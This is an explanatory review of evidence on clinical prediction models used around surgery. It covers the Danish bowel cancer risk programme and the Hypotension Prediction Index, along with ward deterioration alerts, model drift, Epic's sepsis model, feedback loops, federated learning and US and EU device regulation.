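The model sorts patients into four groups by their predicted risk of death within a year: A (below 1%), B (1–5%), C (5–15%) and D (above 15%). *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, Zealand University Hospital's registry entry for a later trial, describes the bundle of care for each group. Patients in groups A and B receive standard enhanced recovery care, which includes early walking, pain control and attention to nutrition, and they have surgery sooner. For patients in groups C and D, the hospital may postpone surgery by two to four weeks while staff help them get fitter, improve their nutrition and treat anaemia. The more intensive bundles also continue after the operation.

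Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026) summarise the results in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*. The researchers built the model from registry data on more than 18,000 patients and tested its predictions on 806 patients who had received standard care. They then compared this group with 194 patients treated under the programme. Severe complications affected 19.1% of the programme's patients and 28.0% of the earlier group. Medical complications, such as pneumonia or heart problems, affected 23.7% and 37.3% respectively. According to *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, "severe" meant a score above 20 on the comprehensive complication index, which combines all of a patient's complications into one number.

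The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports that readmissions fell by 35% and that the programme could free up about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

### How much credit the model deserves

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. If the two groups are treated as simple samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 15 percentage points for severe complications and about 7 to 20 for medical complications.

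The more serious problem is that the groups had surgery at different times. Surgical technique, staffing or the mix of patients may have changed between them. Denmark also introduced a national guideline in 2023 on preparing bowel cancer patients for surgery, so care may have been improving anyway. The University of Copenhagen reports that the sickest patients seemed to benefit most. This is consistent with the intensive bundles having worked, but the sickest patients also had the most complications to avoid. Results for groups A and B would be a useful check because their care changed least, so a large improvement among them would suggest a cause other than the bundles.

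Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, the comparison could not show that the model was necessary. The earlier patients had neither the model nor the bundles, so, as Nikitaras and colleagues point out, the study cannot separate their effects. The university credits the software in its summary, saying that fewer patients had complications "when the AI tool was used", but the improvement may be due to the physiotherapists and dietitians.

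There is some evidence that surgeons could have assigned the bundles themselves. In simulated team meetings at four other hospitals, specialists placed past patients in groups A to D. When they worked without the model, they chose the same group as the model in 21 of 24 cases. The researchers used few cases and picked them to include many high-risk patients, but the agreement suggests that the model would move only a minority of patients to a different bundle.

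A fixed plan can also be wrong for a particular patient. In one case from the simulations, the model put a woman with a bleeding bowel tumour in group D, partly because she was severely anaemic and had limited physical capacity. The team began to debate whether to operate at all, until one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Removing the tumour was the best way to treat the anaemia that had raised her score, and weeks of preparation could have made her worse. Her case supports the surgeons' wish to remain free to overrule the tool.

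Per Pfeiffer, a professor of oncology in Odense, gives a more favourable assessment in Ugeskrift for Læger's *Kunstig intelligens til at forudsige komplikationer efter kræftkirurgi*. He considers the study important because it brought a model into everyday care, which has been slow and difficult elsewhere. The evidence that the model was used in everyday care is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced complications.

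### The AIDPRO-CRC trial

AIDPRO-CRC's design allows it to measure the model's own contribution. Seven Danish hospitals plan to enrol 1,200 patients due to have surgery intended to cure bowel cancer. All will receive one of the four care packages, which are already standard at those hospitals. An experienced surgeon will assess each patient's risk, with the model's prediction in one half of the trial and without it in the other.

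The trial's main aim is to reduce costs without making outcomes worse. Zealand University Hospital expects unaided surgeons to put too many patients in the high-risk groups, so using the model might save money by reserving intensive preparation for those who need it. The researchers calculated that 1,200 patients would give them a 93% chance of detecting a saving of $94.90 per patient. The saving of 18,000 kroner that the University of Copenhagen reported is much larger, at more than $2,000, but most of it presumably comes from the bundles, which both halves of the new trial will receive.

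The trial is much less able to detect a difference in complications. If about 19% of patients have a severe complication, the model would have to change the rate by roughly six percentage points for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A finding of "no difference" would therefore not rule out a modest benefit, or modest harm to patients whom the model wrongly placed in a low-risk group.

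Two smaller studies will accompany the trial. In one, doctors will recommend treatment for 20 past patients, with the model's support for half of them, to test whether the model makes recommendations more consistent. The other will survey clinicians on whether the software gives them relevant information they can act on.

According to the registry entry, the earlier programme halved medical complications, but the published fall was 36%. The trial is also meant to support an application to sell the software in Europe. Ismail Gögenur, who leads the research group, has declared that he is a founder and shareholder of the company that sells the team-meeting software. A randomised comparison is valuable partly because it leaves less room for such interests to affect the result.

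Recruitment began in October 2025. The completion date is February 2028, according to Tundra Space's *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer*, a copy of the registry entry updated in January 2026.

### Two other before-and-after comparisons

An earlier programme for bowel surgery also sorted patients by predicted risk and offered each group different measures. It began using its algorithm in January 2019, and researchers compared 479 patients treated with the algorithm to 1,437 matched patients treated before it was introduced. Kidney injury fell from 11.3% to 8.8% and readmissions from 12% to 8.9%. The researchers call both reductions significant, but a simple test of the published percentages gives borderline support for the fall in readmissions (p about 0.05) and weaker support for the fall in kidney injury (p about 0.10). An analysis that accounts for the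 matching could give a different result.

A conference abstract from October 2025 reports larger changes after a US team built an automated surgical risk score into the patient record. The abstract calls the predictions "real-time" but does not list the inputs, so they may all come from before surgery. The surgeon had to acknowledge a pop-up and an inbox message. The abstract describes no set plan for patients with high scores, so the prediction is less closely tied to a response than in the Danish programme.

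| Patients | Severe complications before | Severe complications after |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, all operations | 58.8% | 46.0% |
| High-risk, open surgery | 61.5% | 46.6% |
| Patients of surgeons without the score | 37.2% | 39.4% |

Returns to the operating room after high-risk open surgery also fell, from 17.6% to 5.5%. Deaths did not change significantly, and neither did results after keyhole or robotic surgery.

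The last row of the table makes this study more informative than most before-and-after studies. If care had improved across the hospital, the patients of surgeons without the score should have done better too. But those patients started with a much lower complication rate, so their results may not show what would have happened to the high-risk group. The high-risk group's complication rate could also have fallen without any patient doing better, if the score began to label somewhat healthier patients as high-risk.

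The study included only 483 patients whose surgeons had the score, and it examined several outcomes and types of surgery, so at least one comparison was more likely to look impressive by chance. The abstract also omits most of the details needed to assess the result, including what surgeons did differently after seeing a high score. Most alerts have achieved little, so a fall of 15 percentage points would be remarkable for a message with no planned response.

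### Wearable monitors after surgery in Oxford

A risk group assigned before surgery cannot show that a patient has started to deteriorate on the ward. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, the protocol for a randomised trial in general surgery patients, states that ward staff typically measure vital signs every four to eight hours. In one study, 59.4% of patients had at least one abnormal vital sign in the four hours before their heart or breathing stopped.

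Researchers in Oxford tried to close that gap for patients who had undergone major surgery on the stomach, oesophagus or nearby organs. The patients wore monitors, and software continuously combined the readings into a single risk score. These live data came from the days after the operation, not from the operation itself. Staff could not see the score for the first 200 patients, but the software displayed it for use in the care of the next 207.

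Staff then checked deteriorating patients more often. In the 36 hours before a death, cardiac arrest or unplanned move to intensive care, the median time between checks was 1 hour with the score and 1.5 hours without it. The time between checks did not change significantly for patients who had none of these events. Nurses' extra checks therefore went to the patients who needed them, which is what a useful score should achieve.

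The effect on outcomes is uncertain. Six of the first 200 patients died in hospital, compared with one of the next 207, but a gap this large would appear in about one in 15 such studies even if the score had no effect. Unplanned intensive care admissions rose slightly, from 10.0% to 12.6%, perhaps because staff rescued patients earlier or perhaps by chance. Length of stay hardly changed.

Patients also wore the devices for more of the available time in the second period, a median of 58% compared with 30% in the first. Perhaps nurses encouraged patients to keep the monitors on once the readings had a use. Because the second group had both more monitoring and a visible score, the study can't show which led to the extra checks.

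### Warnings of low blood pressure during surgery

The Hypotension Prediction Index uses live data from the operation and warns only minutes ahead, which leaves much less time to respond. Its score runs from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold, typically between 70 and 85 in the trials, a protocol helps the anaesthetist choose between fluid, a drug that narrows the blood vessels and a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

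Small trials mostly found that this approach reduces low blood pressure. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, a 2024 analysis, combined nine studies with 364 patients in each group and found a moderate reduction in a measure of how low the pressure fell and for how long. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* describes a pilot trial of face, mouth and throat surgery in which patients had low pressure for a median of 7 minutes with the index and 46 minutes with usual care, though each group had only 25 people.

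Treating predicted hypotension (low blood pressure) can raise blood pressure too far. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with data from 99 patients, those treated with the index had less hypotension but more high blood pressure, and they received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

Clinicians may not carry out a planned response, and this could explain why the 214-patient trial found no difference in blood pressure. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the trial's researchers thought that anaesthetists may not have followed the alerts, because the warning came too late, the treatment steps were too complex or they simply ignored it.

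Patients gain little from steadier blood pressure unless it also prevents complications. A randomised trial of 150 lung surgery patients found fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure with the index. But *Year in Review 2025* reports that kidney injury affected 5 of 75 patients in the index group and 3 of 71 in the other. These numbers are too small to show either benefit or harm.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. All the hospitals had experience with the index. Its manufacturer supplied no products for the trial and took no part in running or analysing it.

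| Measure | With the index (459 patients) | Standard care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Received drugs to support blood pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any kidney injury within 7 days | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Died within 30 days | 5 patients | 4 patients |

Anaesthetists clearly changed their treatment, but none of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. The relative risk of moderate or severe kidney injury was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in this injury from 10% to 5%, and it was less common than expected, so the trial could have missed a smaller benefit.

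Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not collect blood pressure readings during surgery or data on how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. So the index may have prevented low blood pressure without protecting the kidneys, or blood pressure may have been similar in both groups. Almost half of the standard-care patients had advanced monitoring of cardiac output, so their anaesthetists were well placed to keep blood pressure steady without the index.

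da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the numbers*, argue that low pressure may be partly a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation and not the main cause of the kidney injury that follows. Blood flow through the kidneys also depends on the pressure in the veins that drain them, which can rise during abdominal surgery. And drugs that narrow blood vessels can improve the number on the monitor without improving the kidneys' oxygen supply. The "triple low" alerts may have failed for a similar reason.

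The commentary suggests that protecting the kidneys requires combining measures such as controlling blood sugar and fluids and avoiding harmful drugs. *A preventive care strategy to reduce moderate or severe acute kidney injury* (2025) reports BigpAK-2, a randomised trial of such a strategy at 34 European hospitals. Clinicians identified high-risk patients around the time of major surgery using known risk factors and a urine test for kidney stress, not a machine learning model. Moderate or severe kidney injury was less common among patients who received the preventive care. Because every patient in the comparison was already at high risk, the result is evidence for the care but not for the test used to select them.

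### Does the index add to the blood pressure reading?

Critics of the index also question whether it predicts anything that the current blood pressure does not already show. They object to how its developers selected their data. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* explains that the developers counted a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg as low and one above 75 mmHg as normal, and left out the range in between.

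This matters because pressure usually passes through the middle range on its way down. If a patient's pressure is 70 and will be 62 in five minutes, the reading of 70 can enter the data as an example of a coming fall. If another patient's pressure stays at 70 for an hour, the developers' rule excludes that reading from the examples of normal pressure. A model trained on such data can learn that 70 predicts a fall, and it will look very accurate when researchers test it on data selected in the same way. In an operating room, where many patients stay at 70 without harm, it would give more false alarms than the test suggested.

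*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* calls this data leakage, meaning that information about the outcome influenced the choice of inputs. The review describes a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the blood pressure at the same moment had a rank correlation of −0.99, so the index rose as the pressure fell. If that holds generally, an ordinary blood pressure alarm set somewhat above 65 mmHg would sound at almost the same times as the index alarm, without the special sensor.

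The published AUROCs average 0.89 across validation studies, but they cannot settle this dispute because the flaw may have inflated some of them. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) propose more practical measures: how long before hypotension the alert arrives, how many alerts are correct and how many episodes are missed. An anaesthetist could use these to compare the index directly with a simple pressure alarm.

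The small trials also cannot separate the effect of the index from that of the treatment protocol. Anaesthetists who used the index usually had both a warning and a protocol, while the comparison group usually had neither. Earlier treatment under the protocol could have produced the whole benefit, even if the index added no information beyond the blood pressure itself. To separate the two effects, a trial would have to give both groups the same protocol, triggered by the index in one group and by a simple blood pressure threshold in the other.

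### Deterioration systems for general inpatients

The most encouraging results on mortality come from systems that cover hospital wards in general. All three systems below use data that staff record during the hospital stay to identify patients who may deteriorate over the following hours or days.

| System | Response to a high score | Design | Deaths (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
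| Kaiser Permanente, California, 2020 | Remote nurses reviewed the record and called a response nurse at the hospital | 19 hospitals introduced it one after another, without randomisation | Adjusted relative risk 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) within 30 days of an alert |
| Mount Sinai, New York, 2024 | Software alerted the patient's own team or the rapid response team | 2,740 patients on four units, without randomisation | 7.0% against 9.3%; adjusted relative risk 0.76 (0.58 to 0.99) |
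| CONCERN, two US health systems, 2025 | Staff saw a risk score in the record and decided what to do | 74 hospital units randomised, with 60,893 hospital stays | Adjusted hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) for death in hospital |

Kaiser Permanente's programme is the clearest example of a planned response. Remote nurses screened out alerts that needed no action, and a nurse at the hospital then assessed the patient and planned care with the doctor. Researchers compared patients who triggered an alert while the programme was running with similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started it, where nobody saw the alerts. Because hospitals started the programme at different times, general improvement over time is a less likely explanation for the results, but other differences between the hospitals and periods could still explain them.

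The Mount Sinai result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, staff escalated care 12.3 times per 1,000 patient-days on the units with alerts and 11.3 times on the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate was 43% higher with alerts. The confidence interval for deaths only just excludes no effect. The study had only four units, so a good team on one of them could also account for much of the difference.

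CONCERN has the strongest study design but the least defined response. Its model uses nurses' documentation, such as whether they check a patient more often than the routine requires, to alert doctors to a nurse's concern that they may not have noticed. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% while deaths fell, which would make sense if staff recognised deterioration earlier. However, a fall of about a third in the risk of death is very large for a displayed score, and the main result does not include deaths after discharge. An effect of that size needs confirmation at other hospitals before anyone relies on it.

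These findings apply only partly to surgical patients, because the main results combine them with medical patients, who often deteriorate for different reasons. A fast heart rate two days after an operation may be normal, so a model trained on all inpatients could give more false alarms on a surgical ward. The right response may also differ, because a response nurse can start oxygen or antibiotics, but a patient with internal bleeding or a leaking bowel join may need another operation, so the plan has to include a quick way to call a surgeon.

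The ward is nonetheless a more promising place for such a system than the operating room. Kaiser's remote nurses did similar work to the staff of the control tower in the TECTONICS trial, whose advice made no measurable difference. But the tower's staff were advising anaesthetists who were already watching their patients continuously, while Kaiser's nurses were calling about patients who might otherwise have gone unchecked for several hours. Surgical patients may also go hours between checks once they leave the recovery room for an ordinary ward.

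## How live models fail after launch and who must oversee them

A hospital may use a model for years after its fixed trial period, while patients, surgeons and computer systems change. The model's predictions can become less accurate over that time, a problem called model drift. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patient demographics and earlier care among the causes. It also warns that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the AI tools they use.

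### How drift happens

A switch from open to keyhole surgery usually means fewer wound infections, so a model trained on open operations would begin to overestimate that risk. If a hospital starts recording diagnoses more fully, its patients' risk scores may rise even though they are no sicker. A new record system can also change the data the software receives. The control tower in St Louis had far more alerts after its hospital moved to Epic.

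Records from five Florida institutions show how large the changes can be. Ren, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Multi-Partner OneFlorida+ Consortium Data for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, divided each development site's operations by date. At one site, the share of operations that led to intensive care admission rose from 15% in the earlier group to 25% in the latest. Ventilator use after surgery rose from 6% to 12%, while the death rate stayed at about 2%. A model calibrated on the earlier patients could badly underestimate how many intensive care beds the later patients would need.

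The stable death rate suggests that the patients had not become much sicker. The hospital may instead have changed its admission policy or how it assigned the diagnosis and procedure codes that the researchers used to identify both outcomes.

UCLA's data also contain a possible sign of drift. Wingert and colleagues found that the share of surgical inpatients their model classed as high-risk rose between 2013 and 2025. Before the hospital introduced its list, the odds of death were falling slightly among high-risk patients but rising slightly among all surgical inpatients. The model may have been flagging healthier patients over time, or care for the sickest may have improved.

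### How a hospital can detect it

The simplest check compares the number of events the model predicts with the number that occur. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used this observed-to-expected ratio to monitor two live models, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour. The two models drifted in different ways, according to *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*.

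The check is slow because monthly deaths are few. Suppose a surgical department performs 500 operations a month and its model predicts ten deaths. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, 15 or more deaths would occur by chance in about one month in 12. If the excess continued for four months, with 60 deaths against a predicted 40, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. By then, the model would have scored 2,000 patients while underestimating risk.

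Drift can make a model's predictions worse without lowering its AUROC. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. However, the average error in its daily bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but it was no longer well calibrated.

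Regular retraining can slow a model's decline after launch. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared an unchanged model with one retrained every week. Between 2019 and 2024, the unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 and its daily bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. The retrained model's AUROC fell only to 0.838, and its daily bed error in 2024 was 1.78. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly.

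A hospital can also monitor the model's inputs and alerts without waiting for patient outcomes. A sudden jump in average creatinine, or in the share of patients flagged, is visible within days, while the 30-day death rate takes at least a month to measure.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known warning about using a model without local checks comes from the sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018. Epic supplies patient record software to much of the US hospital market, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It covers general inpatients, including surgical patients, and uses data that staff record during the hospital stay, not a live feed from the operating room.

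In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, a method one of the researchers called imprecise in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Counting those scores would make the model look accurate even when the doctor learned nothing new from it.

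The Epic sepsis model seems to have been weaker from the start than its fact sheet suggested, so this was probably not drift. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an average AUROC of 0.65.

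Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

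False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the meta-analysis had largely covered first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). This is a fair defence of the second version, but it doesn't help patients at hospitals that still use the first.

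### How acting on a score changes its accuracy

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 surgical patients a 20% risk of death and another 900 a 1% risk, and both figures are correct for patients who receive usual care. The table shows what could happen if staff acted on the scores in different ways.

| What staff do | Deaths among the 100 with high scores | Deaths among the 900 with low scores | AUROC |
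|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone usual care | 20 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Give high-score patients extra care that halves their deaths | 10 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Withhold treatment from high-score patients | 30 | 9 | 0.85 |
| Cut routine checks on low-score patients | 20 | 18 | 0.72 |

The extra care prevents ten deaths, but the AUROC falls and the model appears to overestimate the risk twofold. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new model will estimate a 10% risk for such patients. With an alert threshold of 15%, it would flag none of them, so they would lose the extra care and the number of deaths would return to 20.

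Withholding treatment has the opposite effect. If doctors take the high scores to mean that intensive care would be futile, ten more patients die and the AUROC rises to 0.85. Retraining would raise the scores of similar patients to 30%, which could make doctors even less likely to treat them.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to limit radiotherapy for dying patients because of its side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival and no longer receive it, although their tumours respond best. They die sooner, and the model looks as accurate as ever.

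The researchers prove that such cases can arise even when patients fall into only two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They also show that, under the same assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed outcomes. In the example above, if 20% of the high-score patients still die after the hospital starts using the model, the extra care has not lowered their death rate.

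A change in AUROC therefore doesn't show by itself whether a model is helping or harming patients. The AUROC is 0.72 in two rows of the table, but using the scores prevented ten deaths in one and caused nine in the other. To interpret the change, a hospital needs to know which patients it treated before the launch and which it treats now.

An alert can also affect whether staff record an outcome. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could make its own prediction look correct. They found no change in overall sepsis rates after the new version launched, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Similarly, a kidney injury alert could lead staff to order more creatinine tests and so record more injuries.

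### Evidence on retraining

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem in a 2023 study using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports results for three scenarios.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
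| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second scenario shows that one model can spoil the data for another. A warning that prevents kidney injury may also prevent a death that would have followed, so the records no longer show how dangerous the patient's original condition was.

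These results are consistent with the benefits of retraining in the emergency department studies, where researchers ran their models on past records. No one had acted on the predictions, so retraining only had to account for changes the models hadn't caused. When a model's own success has changed the data, retraining can make the model worse. A hospital therefore has to find out why accuracy fell before it retrains the model.

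The size of the effect depends on how often staff act on a prediction and how much their action helps. At UCLA, anaesthetists reported changing care in 35 cases, far too few to distort the hospital's data. The Danish bowel cancer programme could have a much larger effect if its bundles prevented complications.

Later work has found the same difficulty outside simulations. When researchers developed the fourth version of SPARRA, a score for the risk of emergency admission, Scottish family doctors could already see scores from the third. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* treats this as a practical problem for the new version, since doctors may already have acted on those scores to reduce some patients' risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such loops an under-recognised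 threat to the models' validity.

Vaid recommends that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction may have influenced, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* A hospital could then leave those patients out of the training data, although the remaining patients would be healthier than average if the model mostly flagged sick ones. Randomly hiding some alerts, as the Yale kidney trial did, would give cleaner data but is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

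### Data failures and downtime

A model can also fail suddenly if part of its data feed breaks. The failure is easy to miss when the software fills each gap with a normal value. At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, the local version of Epic's sepsis model treated patients with no oxygen record as breathing ordinary air. This is sensible when nurses leave the field blank for healthy patients. But if the feed failed, patients who needed oxygen would look healthier than they were, and the model would still score them.

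Models predictably lack reliable scores for some patients. Epic advises that scores from the first hour are unreliable without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so they had no reliable score before sepsis began.

A complete stoppage can be just as hard to notice. UCLA's software sent a new score to the record only if the number had changed, so an anaesthetist could not have told from an unchanged score whether the patient was stable or the program had stopped. This is one reason UCLA's automatic failure alerts were important. Showing the time of the last successful calculation beside each score would also help.

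During planned maintenance or a network failure, staff may lose both the score and the patient record it is based on. When the system is running again, someone has to check that it has processed the results that arrived during the outage and has not sent a burst of outdated alerts.

### Unequal performance between patient groups

A model that works well on average can still work poorly for a particular group. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham. They calculated AUROCs under three definitions of sepsis: one for public health surveillance, one for Medicare's quality measures, and Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use.

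| Patients | Surveillance | Medicare | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Admitted after planned surgery | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Black | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

For surgical patients under the surveillance definition, the model was only a little better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.64). Comparing surgical patients with all patients exaggerates the problem, because two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department and were easy to rank as low-risk. The model predicted better for surgical patients than for people admitted from the emergency department under two definitions, but worse under the third. A hospital would need to choose the definition that matches its purpose, then test the model on its own surgical wards.

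The model ranked patients by risk slightly more accurately among Black patients than among white patients, and Wong and colleagues also found no clear sign of unequal accuracy by race, ethnicity, age or sex. These findings are reassuring, but a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still underestimate the risk in one, so a hospital should also compare calibration between groups.

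Unequal care can also hide a model's errors. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used misses untreated cases. If doctors overlooked more cases in one group, those patients would be counted as free of sepsis, and their low scores would look correct. A model can also make unequal care worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for a group that has historically received poor care, and doctors may then withhold treatment that would have worked.

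### Moving a model to another hospital

The Florida study, published in March 2026, tested federated learning, a way to train a model on several hospitals' patients without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated model settings to a central server. The server combines them into a shared model and sends it back to the hospitals for another round of training.

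Ren and colleagues used only preoperative data from 494,163 operations between 2012 and 2023. They trained models at three sites and kept two others for external testing. The table gives AUROCs for acute kidney injury.

| Model | Tested at site A | Tested at site B | Tested at site C | Tested at the two new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at A only | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Trained at B only | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
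| Trained at C only | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Federated | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Models trained at one site did much worse at the others. Site B's model was excellent at its own site but poor at the others, perhaps because only 1% of its training operations led to kidney injury, compared with 10% at A and 15% at C. The federated model matched or slightly beat each site's own model.

At the new sites, however, the main federated model scored lower for kidney injury than the model from site A alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. A different federated model, built from decision trees, scored 0.82. Federated training can therefore produce one model that works at all the hospitals that helped train it, but a hospital that joins later still has to test the model.

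The main model had an AUROC of 0.97 for death in hospital at the new sites, but this figure is based on only 11 deaths among 13,738 operations, too few to support a firm conclusion.

A new hospital also can't tell from a good AUROC what share of its flags will be correct. At the thresholds the researchers used, 36% of patients flagged for kidney injury at site C developed it, but only 10% at site B. Each site would have to set its own threshold and check calibration locally.

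The researchers simulated the federated network using data from a research database, so they did not face slow connections or differences in how hospitals clean their data. They suggest that a site affected by drift could fine-tune the shared model on recent records. Fine-tuning would be quick but would carry the same risk as any other retraining if clinicians had been acting on the scores.

### When US law treats the software as a medical device

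The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but a 2016 law excludes certain decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and Chen (2026) reports that a revised version followed on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the law.

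Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, without replacing or directing their judgement.
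4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion matters most for intraoperative data. A blood pressure that a nurse records is ordinary medical information, but the continuous trace from an arterial line is a signal. The Hypotension Prediction Index analyses that trace, so it cannot qualify for the exclusion. A model that uses minute-by-minute readings from the anaesthetic record is harder to classify, because the law also mentions patterns.

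Risk scores can fail the third criterion, which, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, bars software from giving a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". An "18% risk of kidney injury" is a specific statement about one condition rather than a list of options, and the 2022 guidance treated such scores as specific outputs. Chen describes the new guidance as more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation, but this may not exempt every risk score.

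Commentators differ on how much the new guidance changes for urgent decisions. The 2022 guidance said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, and National Law Review lists the removal of that wording among the main changes. Hardian Health argues that the removal changes little, because several examples in the new guidance still treat time-critical software as a device. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* also says such software remains regulated, and notes FDA's concern that clinicians rely on software too readily when they have little time. Software that issues warnings during surgery is therefore likely to count as a device even if it uses no waveform.

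UCLA's list is a less clear case. It uses record data and usually gave anaesthetists hours to think, which helps, but it produces a specific risk flag from a random forest, and the basis for that flag is hard to review.

A model's status as a medical device doesn't guarantee that anyone monitors it for drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

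### The position in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and most of it needs an independent assessment before sale. Hospitals can build devices for their own use under lighter rules if they meet certain conditions.

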